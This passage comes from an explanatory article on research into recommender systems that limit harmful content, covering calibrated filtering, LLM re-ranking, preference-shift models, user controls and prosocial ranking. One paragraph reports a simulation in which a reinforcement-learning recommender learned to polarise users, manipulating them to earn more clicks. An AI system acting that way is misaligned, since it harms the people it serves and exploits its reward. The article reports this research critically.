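where α is the largest average share of unwanted videos that the company or user will accept. The second term allows for the next user, whose reactions nobody has seen yet. The losses of the n calibration users add up to n × R(τ). The bound adds a loss of 1, as if the next user flagged everything, and divides by n + 1. If the next user is no different in kind from the others, this is enough to keep the expected loss at or below α.

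Rearranging the bound gives the highest measured risk that the company can accept, which is ((n + 1)α − 1)/n. For α = 0.05:

| Calibration users | Highest measured risk |
|---|---|
| 19 | 0 |
| 99 | 0.040 |
| 999 | 0.049 |
| 9,999 | 0.0499 |

Suppose the measured risk is 0.045 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.038 at a threshold of 0.6. A company with 999 calibration users can use 0.5, but one with 99 has to use 0.6 and remove more videos. With fewer than 19 users, no threshold meets the 0.05 limit, because 1/(n + 1) alone exceeds it.

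Flags are usually much rarer than one in twenty. The study covered only people who had flagged something during the month, and 60% of them flagged fewer than one video in a thousand. If unwanted videos make up 0.1% of a feed and the company wants to halve that, α is 0.0005. The company then needs at least 1,999 calibration users, even if the measured risk is zero.

### Filling the gaps with familiar videos

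A threshold on relevance scores can fail completely when the unwanted video scores highest. De Toni and colleagues give an example with four videos, one scoring 5 and the others scoring 1. If the user objects to the video scoring 5, any threshold high enough to remove it also removes the other three.

The guarantee requires that raising the threshold never raises the loss. Their argument that removing videos can't raise the loss holds for the number of unwanted videos but not for their share. In the example, dropping the three videos that score 1 raises the unwanted share from 25% to 100%. A footnote in the paper fixes this by counting the worst loss at the chosen threshold or any higher one.

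Removing videos also shortens the user's list. De Toni and colleagues fill the gaps with videos that the user has already watched and didn't flag. If the user still wouldn't flag them, each replacement lowers the share of unwanted videos or leaves it unchanged. Repeats can still hold people's attention. About 2.6% of the videos people watched on Kuaishou were ones they had seen before, and they watched them for longer the second time.

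Users flagged about 0.11% of repeated videos on the second viewing but not the first. They had watched these videos for an average of only half a second the first time, so many had probably skipped them without forming an opinion. The method therefore reuses a video only if the user watched more than a minimum share of it, called β.

The main test used data on 5,657 users and 117,695 videos, with lists of 20. Four recommenders supplied the scores for filtering, and another model ranked the remaining videos by predicted viewing time. Unwanted content fell by at least the target amount for every recommender and every target. Simply removing videos often overshot the target and sharply reduced the quality of the ranking. Replacing them preserved more of the quality, but both methods lost videos that users would have liked. Eliminating all unwanted content required removing or replacing every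 new video.

The results also depended on β. When the researchers allowed any unflagged video to be repeated, even one the user had skipped, the method missed its targets. Requiring some viewing time fixed this, but requiring users to have watched at least half of a video, or all of it, left fewer replacements and shorter lists.

Two of the four recommenders learned from flags as well as positive behaviour, and two ignored flags. De Toni and colleagues expected the recommenders that used flags to do better, but these had to replace more videos to achieve the same reduction in exposure, probably because flags were too rare to teach them much. A recommender trained only on positive behaviour can therefore be the better basis for filtering out unwanted videos, provided that the company uses flags to set the filter's threshold.

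### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee limits the average share of unwanted videos across users. If 95 users see no unwanted videos and 5 users see only unwanted videos, the average share is 5% and the feed satisfies a cap of 0.05. *Efficient Conformal Calibration for Paired Recommendation Decisions* (2026) notes the same limitation in its own guarantee, which doesn't protect every user and can also fail when the calibration set is unrepresentative.

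The Kuaishou test used one threshold for everyone, and people who flagged a lot influenced it disproportionately. People who flagged little got a larger reduction than they needed, so the system could have given them the same protection while removing fewer videos. De Toni and colleagues suggest setting a separate threshold for each user who has provided enough data, but most people flag so rarely that few would qualify.

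The mathematics also assumes that new users are exchangeable with the calibration users, meaning that shuffling the two groups together would not change the statistics. Because this assumption may not hold, *Decision4Rec* (2026), which uses a related method, reports how often its predictions succeed in practice. The assumption fails when tastes change. Suppose a company calibrates its threshold in spring, when users flag 4% of the videos that pass. By autumn they are tired of the same cooking challenges and flag 9%. The company's calculation still uses the spring data, so it gives a risk below 5%. Recalibrating would correct this, but only after users had seen and flagged the unwanted videos.

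Even a guarantee that held for every user would cover only what users flag. A viewer with an eating disorder who never flags a crash-diet video has a loss of zero, however many she sees. Replacement could make matters worse for her, because the method counts a video as safe if she watched enough of it and didn't object, so her favourite crash-diet videos would qualify. Protecting her would require a loss based on specialists' judgement and a different source of replacements.

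### Re-ranking with a language model

A company can also ask a language model which posts are harmful and rank those posts lower. To cover a new kind of harm, such as a dangerous challenge that appeared last week, the company may only need to write a new description instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (Oak, Haroon and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on text from social media.

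Their method is to show the model two posts at a time and ask which is more harmful, allowing "none" as an answer. A post gets a point each time the model picks it, and the posts with the fewest points go first. The researchers tried three versions of the instructions. One left harm undefined, another listed six categories of harm with examples of each, and the third gave sample posts that experts or paid workers had labelled harmful.

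The main dataset had 9,832 harmful YouTube videos and 2,679 harmless ones. The six categories of harm were misinformation, hate and harassment, addictive content, clickbait, sexual content and physical harm. The researchers drew 100 random lists of 20 videos at each of five levels, from 10% to 50% harmful. They compared GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, with two existing tools. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores comments for toxicity, and OpenAI's Moderation tool scores text for categories such as hate, sexual content and violence.

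One measure was how far down the list the first harmful video appeared. The table converts this measure into positions in a list of 20 and adds the best possible result.

| Average position of the first harmful video | 10% harmful | 30% harmful | 50% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | 6.4 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Perspective | 8.3 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9.3 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5, harm undefined | 10.7 | 5.0 | 2.9 |
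| GPT-3.5, with categories | 11.3 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| GPT-3.5, with sample posts | 11.7 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Perfect order | 19 | 15 | 11 |

The language model beat both tools at every level of harm, even without a definition, but its ranking was far from perfect. In lists that were 30% harmful, a user would still meet a harmful video around fifth place, even though there were enough harmless videos to fill the first fourteen places.

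The other main measure gives each position half the weight of the one above it. Let S be the sum of the weights of the positions that hold harmless posts. Then

Ranking score = (S − worst possible S) ÷ (best possible S − worst possible S)

so 1 is a perfect order and 0 is the worst. In a list of four posts, two of them harmful, the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. With the harmless posts in first and third place, S is 0.625. The best possible S is 0.75 and the worst is 0.1875, so the ranking score is 0.78. Moving the harmless posts to second and fourth place would reduce it to 0.22, which shows how much the first position counts. At 30% harm, the original lists scored 0.710, OpenAI Moderation raised this to 0.760 and GPT-3.5 with sample posts raised it to 0.864. This measure looks more flattering than the position of the first harmful video because the top few places dominate it.

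The language model did better on the YouTube data partly because neither of the two older tools was designed to detect clickbait or misleading medical claims, which count as harmful there. On a set of comments that Jigsaw had labelled for toxicity, both tools beat the language model. Oak and colleagues suspect that Perspective was trained on this data, which is plausible but wouldn't explain why OpenAI's tool also did better. On a set of posts labelled for hate speech, all the methods ranked the posts almost perfectly. The language model's advantage therefore seems to lie mostly in handling a broad definition of harm.

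The definition therefore matters. This study's definition counts video-game play and celebrity gossip as harmful, and lists "how to" as an example of exaggerated wording in clickbait titles. A model that followed it literally might push down "How to order coffee in Spanish", the lesson Ruth had opened the app to watch.

Results also depended on the model. With sample posts, Mistral-7B, a small model that anyone can run, scored 0.824 on the lists that were 30% harmful. Llama2-13B scored 0.684, which was worse than leaving the lists unchanged. Both models are old, and newer ones may do much better.

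The method needs many calls to the model. Twenty posts make 190 pairs, and comparing each pair in both orders takes 380 calls. Someone who sees 200 posts a day in batches of 20 would need 3,800 calls. Scoring each post for harm separately would take 20 calls per batch, and the company could reuse the scores for every other user who might see those posts. Comparing pairs may give better judgements, but Oak and colleagues didn't test how much of the improvement would remain if posts were scored separately. They acknowledge that the cost could be a problem at the scale of a social network and suggest small models that a company can run itself.

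No users took part in the test, so it can't show how much harmful content people would avoid. Moving a video down helps if the person stops before reaching it. In an endless feed, the last video in one batch comes just before the first in the next, and a user who watches all twenty videos in a batch sees every harmful one anyway.

### When recommendations change tastes

A feed could lead people towards harm by changing what they want, even if a filter removed every harmful post. A man who is shown only workout videos may become interested in extreme dieting and look for it elsewhere. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this problem. Three of its authors worked at Meta.

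In their model, the recommender never shows anything harmful. At each step, the user either accepts a recommendation or looks for something independently, and only the second choice can lead to harmful content. Let q be the probability that someone who looks independently picks something harmful. Then

P(harm) = (1 − P(click)) × q

The company wants clicks but subtracts a penalty for harm, with weight w:

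Objective = P(click) − w × P(harm) = (1 + wq) × P(click) − wq

If tastes never change, q is fixed and the objective is highest when P(click) is highest, so changing the penalty weight w would not change the feed. The best way to avoid harm would be to show the most clickable safe posts, because they keep people from looking elsewhere.

Chee and colleagues then let tastes move towards whatever the user consumes. As in the embeddings described earlier, tastes and items are lists of numbers, and after each choice

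New taste = b × original taste + a × chosen item + (1 − a − b) × current taste

The number a measures how strongly an item attracts the user, and b measures the pull of the user's original taste. In most of the experiments, b was 0.15 and a was 0.5 for harmless items. With these values, someone who kept choosing the same harmless item would end up with a taste made up of about 77% that item and 23% their original taste.

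Now q depends on the recommendations. Here is an invented example for the man who likes workouts, with w = 10.

| | P(click) | q | P(harm) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workouts, first week | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.60 |
| Pottery, first week | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.40 |
| Workouts, after six months | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.060 | 0.25 |
| Pottery, after six months | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.73 |

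In the first week, workouts get more clicks than pottery and carry a lower probability of harm, so a week-long test would favour them. After six months of workouts, he clicks slightly more than he would have after six months of pottery, but extreme dieting makes up far more of what he finds when he looks elsewhere, and his probability of harm is nearly seven times as high.

A company can fail badly at finding the best long-run feed if it alternates between two calculations, a common way for engineers to solve problems with two unknowns. It finds the best recommendations for the user's present tastes, works out what tastes those recommendations would eventually produce, then repeats both steps with the new tastes. The first step treats tastes as fixed, so the penalty has no effect and the company picks the most clickable posts. In the example, it starts with workouts, predicts that the man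 will come to love workouts, and chooses workouts again.

The size of the penalty does not affect this sequence. Pottery beats workouts in the long run by 0.48 with a weight of 10 and by 5.07 with a weight of 100, but the alternating method recommends workouts in both cases. Chee and colleagues prove that the method's loss can be arbitrarily large.

The paper's own method adjusts the recommendations and the resulting tastes together. For each small change to the recommendations, it calculates the direct effect on a score that rewards clicks and penalises harm, then adds the indirect effect through the user's eventual tastes. It keeps making changes that raise the score. It can still miss the best solution, because it stops when no small change helps, and a very different set of recommendations may score higher.

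They tested it on films from MovieLens. A film counted as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for sex, violence, profanity, drugs or frightening scenes. They used five genres, each with 100 films and 100 users, and set the penalty weight to 100. The table gives the long-run probabilities for three genres.

| | Joint method: click | Joint method: harm | Alternating: click | Alternating: harm |
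|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.810 | 0.055 | 0.774 | 0.070 |
| Science fiction | 0.812 | 0.037 | 0.742 | 0.055 |
| Fantasy | 0.649 | 0.034 | 0.662 | 0.034 |

For science fiction, the joint method cut the probability of harm by about a third and drew more clicks. For fantasy, the two methods were nearly equal. The paper's reported improvements of up to 77% are relative to random recommendations, which no company would use.

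The users' starting tastes came from real ratings, but the equations above determined everything they did afterwards. The experiment therefore shows that the alternating method can do worse with realistic starting points, not that real tastes change this way. A severe rating for swearing is also a weak stand-in for harm. But the argument against relying on filters alone depends only on the assumption that what people watch affects what they look for later.

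A company that planned in this way would be choosing what its users come to like. The man in the example never asked to become interested in pottery. Chee and colleagues mention other researchers who think recommendations that shift people's preferences are a form of manipulation. An ordinary ranking also shifts preferences, but it isn't designed to produce a particular shift.

Planning for clicks alone is more worrying. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), Kasirzadeh and Evans studied a recommender that used Q-learning, a way of learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. It consistently learned to polarise its simulated users, because changing them led to more clicks. The simulation was highly abstract, and Kasirzadeh and Evans say it reveals little about how the problem would appear with real people. But it shows why a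 planner needs a penalty for harm, and why an error in that penalty could be serious. If the harm score missed some kind of extreme content, a planner could learn to make people want it.

### Discouraging long sessions

None of the repair clips that kept Ruth up until midnight would set off a harm detector. Her problem was how many she watched, so a useful response would depend on how long she had been watching.

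Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, propose a recommender with two modules. The engagement module gets a reward of +1 when the user accepts a recommendation and −1 when the user rejects it. The other module discourages excessive sessions. It gets +1 when the user avoids content and −1 when use is prolonged. Each module keeps a running estimate of how well each kind of content serves its aim, and updates it after feedback:

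New estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate)

A high learning rate makes recent feedback count for more, so the module adapts quickly when the user changes.

All the users were simulated. Each combined a habitual system, which repeats whatever has been rewarding, with a planning system, which considers consequences. The two systems resemble the impulsive and reflective selves in Kleinberg and colleagues' model. Users could do something good for themselves, wait, or use social media, where a short visit had a 50% chance of turning into a long one with unpleasant after-effects. The researchers varied the balance between habit and planning, and how much of the content was addictive. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

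For comparison, the researchers built a recommender in which both modules pursued engagement. When most content was addictive, it led most users to choose short-term rewards too often, which the researchers classed as addicted behaviour. When most content wasn't addictive, users gradually left. In both cases, few users settled into a balance between social media and healthier activities.

Replacing one engagement module with the discouraging module produced more balanced users, but many eventually stopped using the service. Lowering the engagement module's learning rate helped because it gave the discouraging module time to adapt. The paired-trained recommender, which updated both modules with every interaction, worked best. It made balanced use more stable and substantially reduced addiction, and it still worked with 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

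The published summary doesn't quantify these improvements. The result is also partly built into the simulation, because the researchers decided which content was addictive and what happened after a long session, and they rewarded the discouraging module for preventing such sessions. Real users may react differently. Someone whose app becomes dull late at night might open another app instead of going to bed. Even in the simulation, some addiction persisted when conditions were difficult.

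The design still usefully demonstrates that a recommender can include an incentive to let people leave. Before a company could try it, someone would have to decide when a session becomes excessive. The discouraging module gets the same −1 for a long session whatever the user was watching, so it would discourage two hours of Spanish lessons as much as two hours of repair clips, unless Ruth could indicate which she wanted less of.

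## Letting users say what they do not want

Ruth could tell the app that she wants fewer repair clips. Most apps have a "not interested" button for this, but presses of the button are poor training labels for a model.

### Why a press is a poor label

Many people don't know the buttons exist. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, surveyed American adults who use YouTube and weighted the answers to match that population. They estimate that 56% knew about "Not interested" and 35% knew about "Don't recommend channel". Among people who knew about "Not interested" and had received unwanted recommendations, 83% had used it. But the Kuaishou data showed that even people who use such buttons press them rarely, so most unwanted videos get no label.

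A press is also ambiguous. Ruth might press the button because she has seen the clip before, dislikes the presenter, is tired of home repairs or wants to go to bed. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 people for *Filtering Discomforting Recommendations with Large Language Models*. One watched horror during the day but found it awful at night. Thirteen found the buttons' options too vague to express their reasons. Eleven worried that something they wanted to hide for a while might disappear for good, and twelve disliked not knowing whether their feedback had been processed.

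A user's other activity can also outweigh a single press of "not interested". Suppose a simple recommender estimates Ruth's interest in home repairs by averaging +1 for every repair clip she finishes and −1 for every press. After 40 clips and one press, her score is 39/41, or 0.95. If the company counts the press 20 times, her score is still 0.33. Counting it 40 times would reduce the score to zero, but then one accidental tap could cancel out weeks of viewing.

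### Do the buttons work?

The largest independent test comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Does This Button Work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022) studied 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Popular Science's *Clicking 'dislike' on YouTube probably doesn't do much to customize your feed* explains that pressing the button sent YouTube one of four kinds of feedback, depending on the volunteer's group, and did nothing in a control group.

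The extension recorded about 568 million recommended videos. Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it resembled a video the volunteer had already rejected. Research assistants and a machine learning model judged the resemblance. One volunteer rejected a video about a grandmother who damaged her bones by eating cookie dough every week. Three months later, YouTube was still recommending videos about people who had eaten or drunk something harmful.

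Liu, Wu and Resnick used automated accounts instead of volunteers. In August 2022, each account watched 40 videos on one of four topics, such as atheist criticism of religion or right-wing American politics. It then tried to remove the topic from its recommendations by repeating a single method up to 40 times. The researchers compared the top ten recommendations before and after these attempts.

| Control | Bad recommendations prevented (volunteers) | Fall in recommendations on the topic (automated accounts, homepage) |
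|---|---|---|
| Don't recommend channel | 43% | 49% |
| Remove from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Dislike | 12% | 30% or 45% |
| Not interested | 11% | 88% |

The two figures for "Dislike" are for disliking newly recommended videos and previously watched ones.

"Not interested" came last in one study and first in the other. The most likely reason is that the automated accounts pressed the button repeatedly and watched nothing else in the meantime, whereas a volunteer could press it once and then watch something similar. The automated test was also small, with only five accounts for each combination of topic and method, and it found no significant effect on the recommendations beside a video, which matter most to someone like Ruth who goes from one clip to the next.

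YouTube objected that Mozilla had misunderstood the controls, saying they apply to a particular video or channel and don't block a whole topic, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This may explain some of Mozilla's results, but the test with automated accounts suggests that pressing "Not interested" enough times does reduce recommendations on a topic, including videos from channels the account never rejected. Users can't easily tell how widely a press will affect their recommendations. Both tests use data from several years ago, so YouTube's controls may work differently now.

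### Asking in words

A written request can be much more specific than a button press. Leech's *How to train your algorithm* describes several tools that let users make one. Instagram's Your Algorithm, launched in the United States in December 2025, shows people the topics it predicts they want in Reels and lets them edit the list or add to it. On Threads, Meta's text-based app, users in the test of Dear Algo could write a post beginning "dear algo" to ask for more or less of something, for example to avoid spoilers for the end of *Stranger Things*. The changes are temporary. If the user's profile is public, so is the request, and other people can repost it. Someone who wants fewer posts about miscarriage may not want to say so publicly.

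In October 2026 Facebook introduced a list of topics that users can manage for both its main feed and Reels. It may also ask people who press "Interested" or "Not interested" to explain what they liked or disliked. This should make their feedback less ambiguous, since Ruth can write that she likes repair clips but doesn't want them late at night. Meta says recommendations change within the same session.

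In its announcement, Meta explains only in general terms how a written request affects the ranking. Language models interpret the request, and the system combines the text with its existing data about the user. Meta doesn't say how much weight a request gets against past behaviour. It also gives no figures on how often the feed does what people ask, how long a change lasts or whether users are more satisfied afterwards. An immediate response may feel effective even if the old topics return within a week, as Mozilla's volunteers complained.

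### A filter for personal discomfort

Independent researchers have published more detail about how such tools can work. Liu, Li and colleagues built DiscomfortFilter, a browser extension for Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site. Users write rules in ordinary language and can switch each one on or off. A language model checks every recommendation against the active rules, and the extension hides any recommendation that matches. It filters recommendations after Zhihu has made them, so it doesn't need access to Zhihu's own models.

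People often struggle to say what bothers them, so the tool first shows them a profile of their apparent tastes:

1. When the user clicks an item, the tool pairs it with an item that appeared at the same time and that the user ignored.
2. A language model suggests why this user preferred the first, and reduces each item to a feature, such as "travel stories" or "parenting advice".
3. The tool draws an arrow from the ignored feature to the chosen one, and merges similar features as the network grows.
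4. PageRank, an algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages, orders the features. A feature ranks highly if many arrows lead to it, especially from other highly ranked features.

The user then discusses the profile with a chatbot, which proposes rules for the user to edit and approve. One participant discovered that the site had wrongly listed conflicts between wives and their mothers-in-law among her interests, so she added a rule against the subject. The filter then hid parts of a novel she liked. She found the missing parts in the filter's record of hidden items and added an exception for fiction.

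In the main test, 24 people used the filter for a week, and all of them preferred it to the "not interested" button. On average, the filter checked 1,093 items per person and hid 124. Each participant then labelled ten random hidden items and ten random visible ones. Participants wanted to hide 72.1% of the hidden items they labelled. The filter had hidden 173 of the 205 unwanted items in the labelled sample, which the paper reports as a recall of 84.4%.

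That recall figure is too flattering, because half of the labelled items were hidden ones, whereas the filter hid only 11% of what it checked. If the labelled items were typical, the numbers for an average participant look like this:

| | Hidden | Left visible |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 124 | 969 |
| Share that the user wanted hidden | 72.1% | 13.3% |
| Estimated number of unwanted items | 89 | 129 |

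The filter therefore caught only about 41% of the unwanted items. It reduced the unwanted share of the feed from about 20% to 13%, but also hid about 35 items per person that the user did not want to lose. This is a useful improvement, but much smaller than you would expect from a recall of 84%.

Over the first five days after a user set a rule, the share of recommendations that it caught declined steadily. Liu, Li and colleagues think Zhihu's recommender was learning, because users could no longer click on the hidden items. That is plausible, and if so, a filter can improve a feed from outside the recommender. But the study had no comparison group, and some subjects may have become less popular during those days.

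These results took a lot of work from participants, who on average each sent about 35 messages to the chatbot and added or changed rules about 23 times in one week. Most had university degrees, and they had agreed to take part in a study, so ordinary users would probably do less.

### Ranking by 78 values

Some people would rather ask for more of certain qualities in their feed than list subjects to ban. *Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser extension for X that lets users raise or lower posts according to 78 values, including "Wisdom", "Cheerful" and "Restraint". The researchers began with 145 values from six academic lists. They cut these to 111 by removing values that a model couldn't judge from a single post, such as diversity of content. Then they merged values that tended to appear in the same posts (a correlation of at least 0.6).

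Alexandria collects about 70 posts from the user's feed. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value the user has chosen, from 0 (absent) to 2 (strong). The user gives each value a weight between −1 and 1, and a post's score is the weighted sum of its ratings, as in X's value model.

Suppose Ruth gives "Knowledge" a weight of 1, "Cheerful" 0.5 and "Spam" −1. The ratings below are invented.

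| Post | Knowledge | Cheerful | Spam | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash-diet guide | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Spanish verb of the day | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Joke about a leaking tap | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Advert for miracle glue | 0 | 1 | 2 | −1.5 |

The ranking follows Ruth's instructions, but it puts a cheerful crash-diet guide full of facts first. None of the values she chose measures harm to the reader.

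To check the ratings, five people labelled 30 posts for each of 12 values. The model agreed with them about whether a value was present 81.2% of the time, though agreement was as low as 68.8% for one value. Alexandria only reorders posts, but that can change what people read. *The Ranking Effect* (Chan, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found, in an experiment with screenshots of Reddit's popular feed, that moving a post from the top to between sixth and tenth place made the odds of people choosing it about 40% lower.

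Kolluri and colleagues interviewed 12 users, 10 of whom preferred the full library to a single list of values. In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes and re-ranked their feeds about seven times on average. The 44 who had the full library set weights for nearly half of the values, and 32% of them weighted even the least popular one, which the researchers take as evidence that people need a large library. However, paid participants with ten minutes to fill may try many settings they would never use at home. The experiment also didn't measure whether people felt better with the resulting feeds.

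*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that requires less adjustment, in which people's answers to a survey about their values set the weights. Participants then see the new feed beside Twitter's engagement ranking and try to pick the one that reflects a value they hold strongly. This tests whether people can recognise the value in the feed, but they could recognise it without benefiting from the feed.

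### Feedback over several months

Meta staff and outside researchers have planned a different experiment, in which Facebook's feed would respond to changes in participants' experience over months. *A Unique Experiment That Could Make Social Media Better*, a 2023 WIRED article by Stray and Hadfield, two of the researchers, describes the plan. For three months, volunteers would repeatedly answer questions about good experiences on Facebook, such as spending time with friends or getting useful advice. The researchers would then model how the sources and topics in each person's feed related to the answers. In a second run, they would use the model to choose posts predicted to improve later answers.

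The second run is essential because changing the feed would test whether the posts make a difference. People who see many posts from friends may report more support because they have more friends, and showing such posts to a lonely person might not help. The method also wouldn't require users to diagnose the problem themselves. Ruth could report that Facebook rarely leaves her feeling supported without knowing which posts are responsible.

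Meta agreed to pay the University of Toronto to manage the academic side, but not to fund the outside researchers' own work. The contract guaranteed publication, subject only to legitimate privacy and confidentiality concerns, and if the project stopped, the researchers could explain why publicly. The experiment hadn't run when Stray and Hadfield wrote about it, and they warned that either side could still derail it.

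### Legal rights to another feed

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to offer a feed that isn't personalised, but the personalised feed can remain the default. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that when the company makes the chronological feed the default, "people use the app a lot less" (quoted by Leech).

In 2026, Australia proposed a similar right called "my feed, my way". Its planned legislation would also make companies responsible for protecting under-18s from pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders. The Straits Times' *The algorithms powering our social feeds* cites a 2025 survey of over 6,000 people in six countries, in which only one in five said they would switch off personalised recommendations.

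Switching off ranking also removes the predictions that keep unwanted posts away. When Facebook tested this, users hid 50% more posts, according to Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021). They also spent more time on the site, apparently because they had to search for anything interesting. That conflicts with Mosseri's experience at Instagram, so the effect on use may depend on the app. Either way, a right to leave the personalised feed doesn't give people one based on what they say they want.

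The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors come closer to that. They advise platforms to give children's explicit feedback priority over signals from their behaviour. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform protects minors as the Digital Services Act requires. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) makes a similar suggestion for users in general, and includes signals that are "deliberative, clear, or onerous" among those a platform could use. A signal that takes some effort to give is more likely to reflect what a person wants on reflection, but fewer people will give it.

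### Who benefits from control

User controls work best for people who know what they want to avoid and differ from most other users. A reader who has survived abuse can exclude stories about it, while readers who value those stories can still see them. A person recovering from an eating disorder can ask for no dieting videos, even though her viewing history suggests she would watch them.

Written requests can also help the reflective self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe. At breakfast, Ruth can ask the feed not to show repair clips after ten at night. But if the feed acts on new requests immediately, she can reverse this one at eleven, when she is tired and wants one more clip. A company could let her choose to delay such reversals until the next morning, which would make the request more like the commitments in SwitchTube.

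Someone who is still seeking out extreme diet videos won't write a rule against them, and a request box lets her ask for more of them faster. The company would need to detect harm to know which requests to refuse. Children may also not recognise a harmful pattern in their feeds, or know that they can change it. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds* (2025) therefore recommends giving users a choice of recommenders and also setting protective defaults for minors, which would give children some protection before they open the settings.

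## Ranking for effects on society

Ruth's own wishes are a good guide to how many repair clips she should see, because the clips affect hardly anyone else. But if every night she reads political posts that insult the other party, and she comes to despise its voters, some of the harm falls on neighbours and colleagues who never saw the posts. She may also enjoy the insults, so a satisfaction survey or a request box wouldn't necessarily remove them.

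Prosocial ranking is meant to improve relations between people or the quality of public discussion. Most experiments have tried to reduce affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party rather than disagreement about policy. The usual measure is a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each party's supporters from 0 to 100.

### Turning a social aim into a score

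No button records that a post made someone less willing to accept an election result, so a company can't train a model on such reactions as it would on likes. Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, get round this by borrowing from social science. Researchers there have long needed definitions precise enough for different people to apply in the same way, and a language model can apply them too. A "societal objective function" takes five steps:

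1. Choose an established concept. Jia and colleagues chose eight "anti-democratic attitudes": dislike of opposing partisans, support for undemocratic practices, support for partisan violence, support for undemocratic candidates, opposition to bipartisanship, distrust of people in general, reluctance to mix with opponents, and biased judgement of politicised facts. An earlier study had measured all eight while testing 25 interventions on 32,059 people.
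2. Write rules for rating posts. Each post gets 1 to 3 points for how strongly it would promote each attitude, so totals run from 8 to 24. For dislike of opponents, a post gets 1 point if it has neither partisan name-calling nor emotion or exaggeration, 2 if it has one of these and 3 if it has both.
3. Check that people agree. Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.895.
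4. Give the same rules to a language model. The researchers refined the instructions for GPT-4 on 205 of the posts and tested them on the other 200. GPT-4's totals had a correlation of 0.75 with the human ones.
5. Put the posts with the lowest totals first, and test the feed on people.

Agreement between raters shows that they applied the rules in the same way, but the rules may still not measure the intended concept. The instructions for GPT-4 to score support for undemocratic practices give 3 points to a post that supports such a practice and contains name-calling and emotion. A post with name-calling or emotion but no such support gets 2. A rude post blaming the other party for potholes therefore gets 2 points, but the rules don't specify a score for a calm post urging a governor to ignore the courts.

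GPT-4 matched the human ratings for this attitude on only 72.5% of posts. The humans gave 99% of posts a 1, so a program that always answered 1 would have done much better. These mistakes barely affected the overall order, but the total probably measures tone as well as threats to democracy.

In March 2023 Jia and colleagues tested the human ratings on 1,380 American Democrats and Republicans. Each person either saw no feed or spent about seven minutes reading 60 political posts in one of six mock feeds. The table compares each group's hostility towards the other party with that of people whose feed put the most engaging posts first.

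| Feed | Difference in hostility (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 |
| Newest first | −4.8 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | −3.2 (not significant) |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 (not significant) |
| No feed | −8.1 |

In a second experiment with 558 people, GPT-4's ratings reduced hostility about as much as the human ratings. Neither form of downranking reduced the time people spent reading. But most of the effect came from people with weak party loyalties, and no feed changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election.

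In Jia and colleagues' experiment, downranking did no better than showing the newest posts first, which requires no model of democracy. Newest-first order had no detectable effect on polarisation when researchers working with Meta tried it on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 election, so the downranking result may not fully carry over to real feeds. The experiment's mock feed was entirely political, while politics takes up only a small part of most people's feeds.

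### A test on people's own feeds

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on X that targeted the same eight attitudes and was later published in *Science*. A browser extension re-ranked feeds as people opened them, and a language model flagged any political post that expressed at least four of the eight.

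The experiment ran in the summer of 2024 and 1,256 people completed it. After three days with an unchanged feed, one group spent a week with flagged posts pushed far down, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with its control group. Another group had an average of about 11 flagged posts a day added, which raised exposure by 23%. The table gives the preprint's results on scales of 0 to 100, with 95% confidence intervals for warmth.

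| | Fewer flagged posts | More flagged posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

Increasing and reducing exposure had opposite effects on feelings, which makes it much more convincing that the posts were responsible. The effect on warmth is small, though, and both intervals come close to zero. The differences in emotion had disappeared by the final survey. Use of X didn't change significantly in either group.

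Piccardi and colleagues recruited only people whose X feeds were at least 5% political, and the average share was 32%. Someone who uses X for football results would see few posts of the kind the researchers moved down.

### Favouring what both sides value

One way to fill the space left by demoted hostile posts is bridging, which means favouring content that people from opposed groups both value. X's Community Notes, which adds user-written context to misleading posts, selects notes this way, and Meta once used a similar signal to rank comments.

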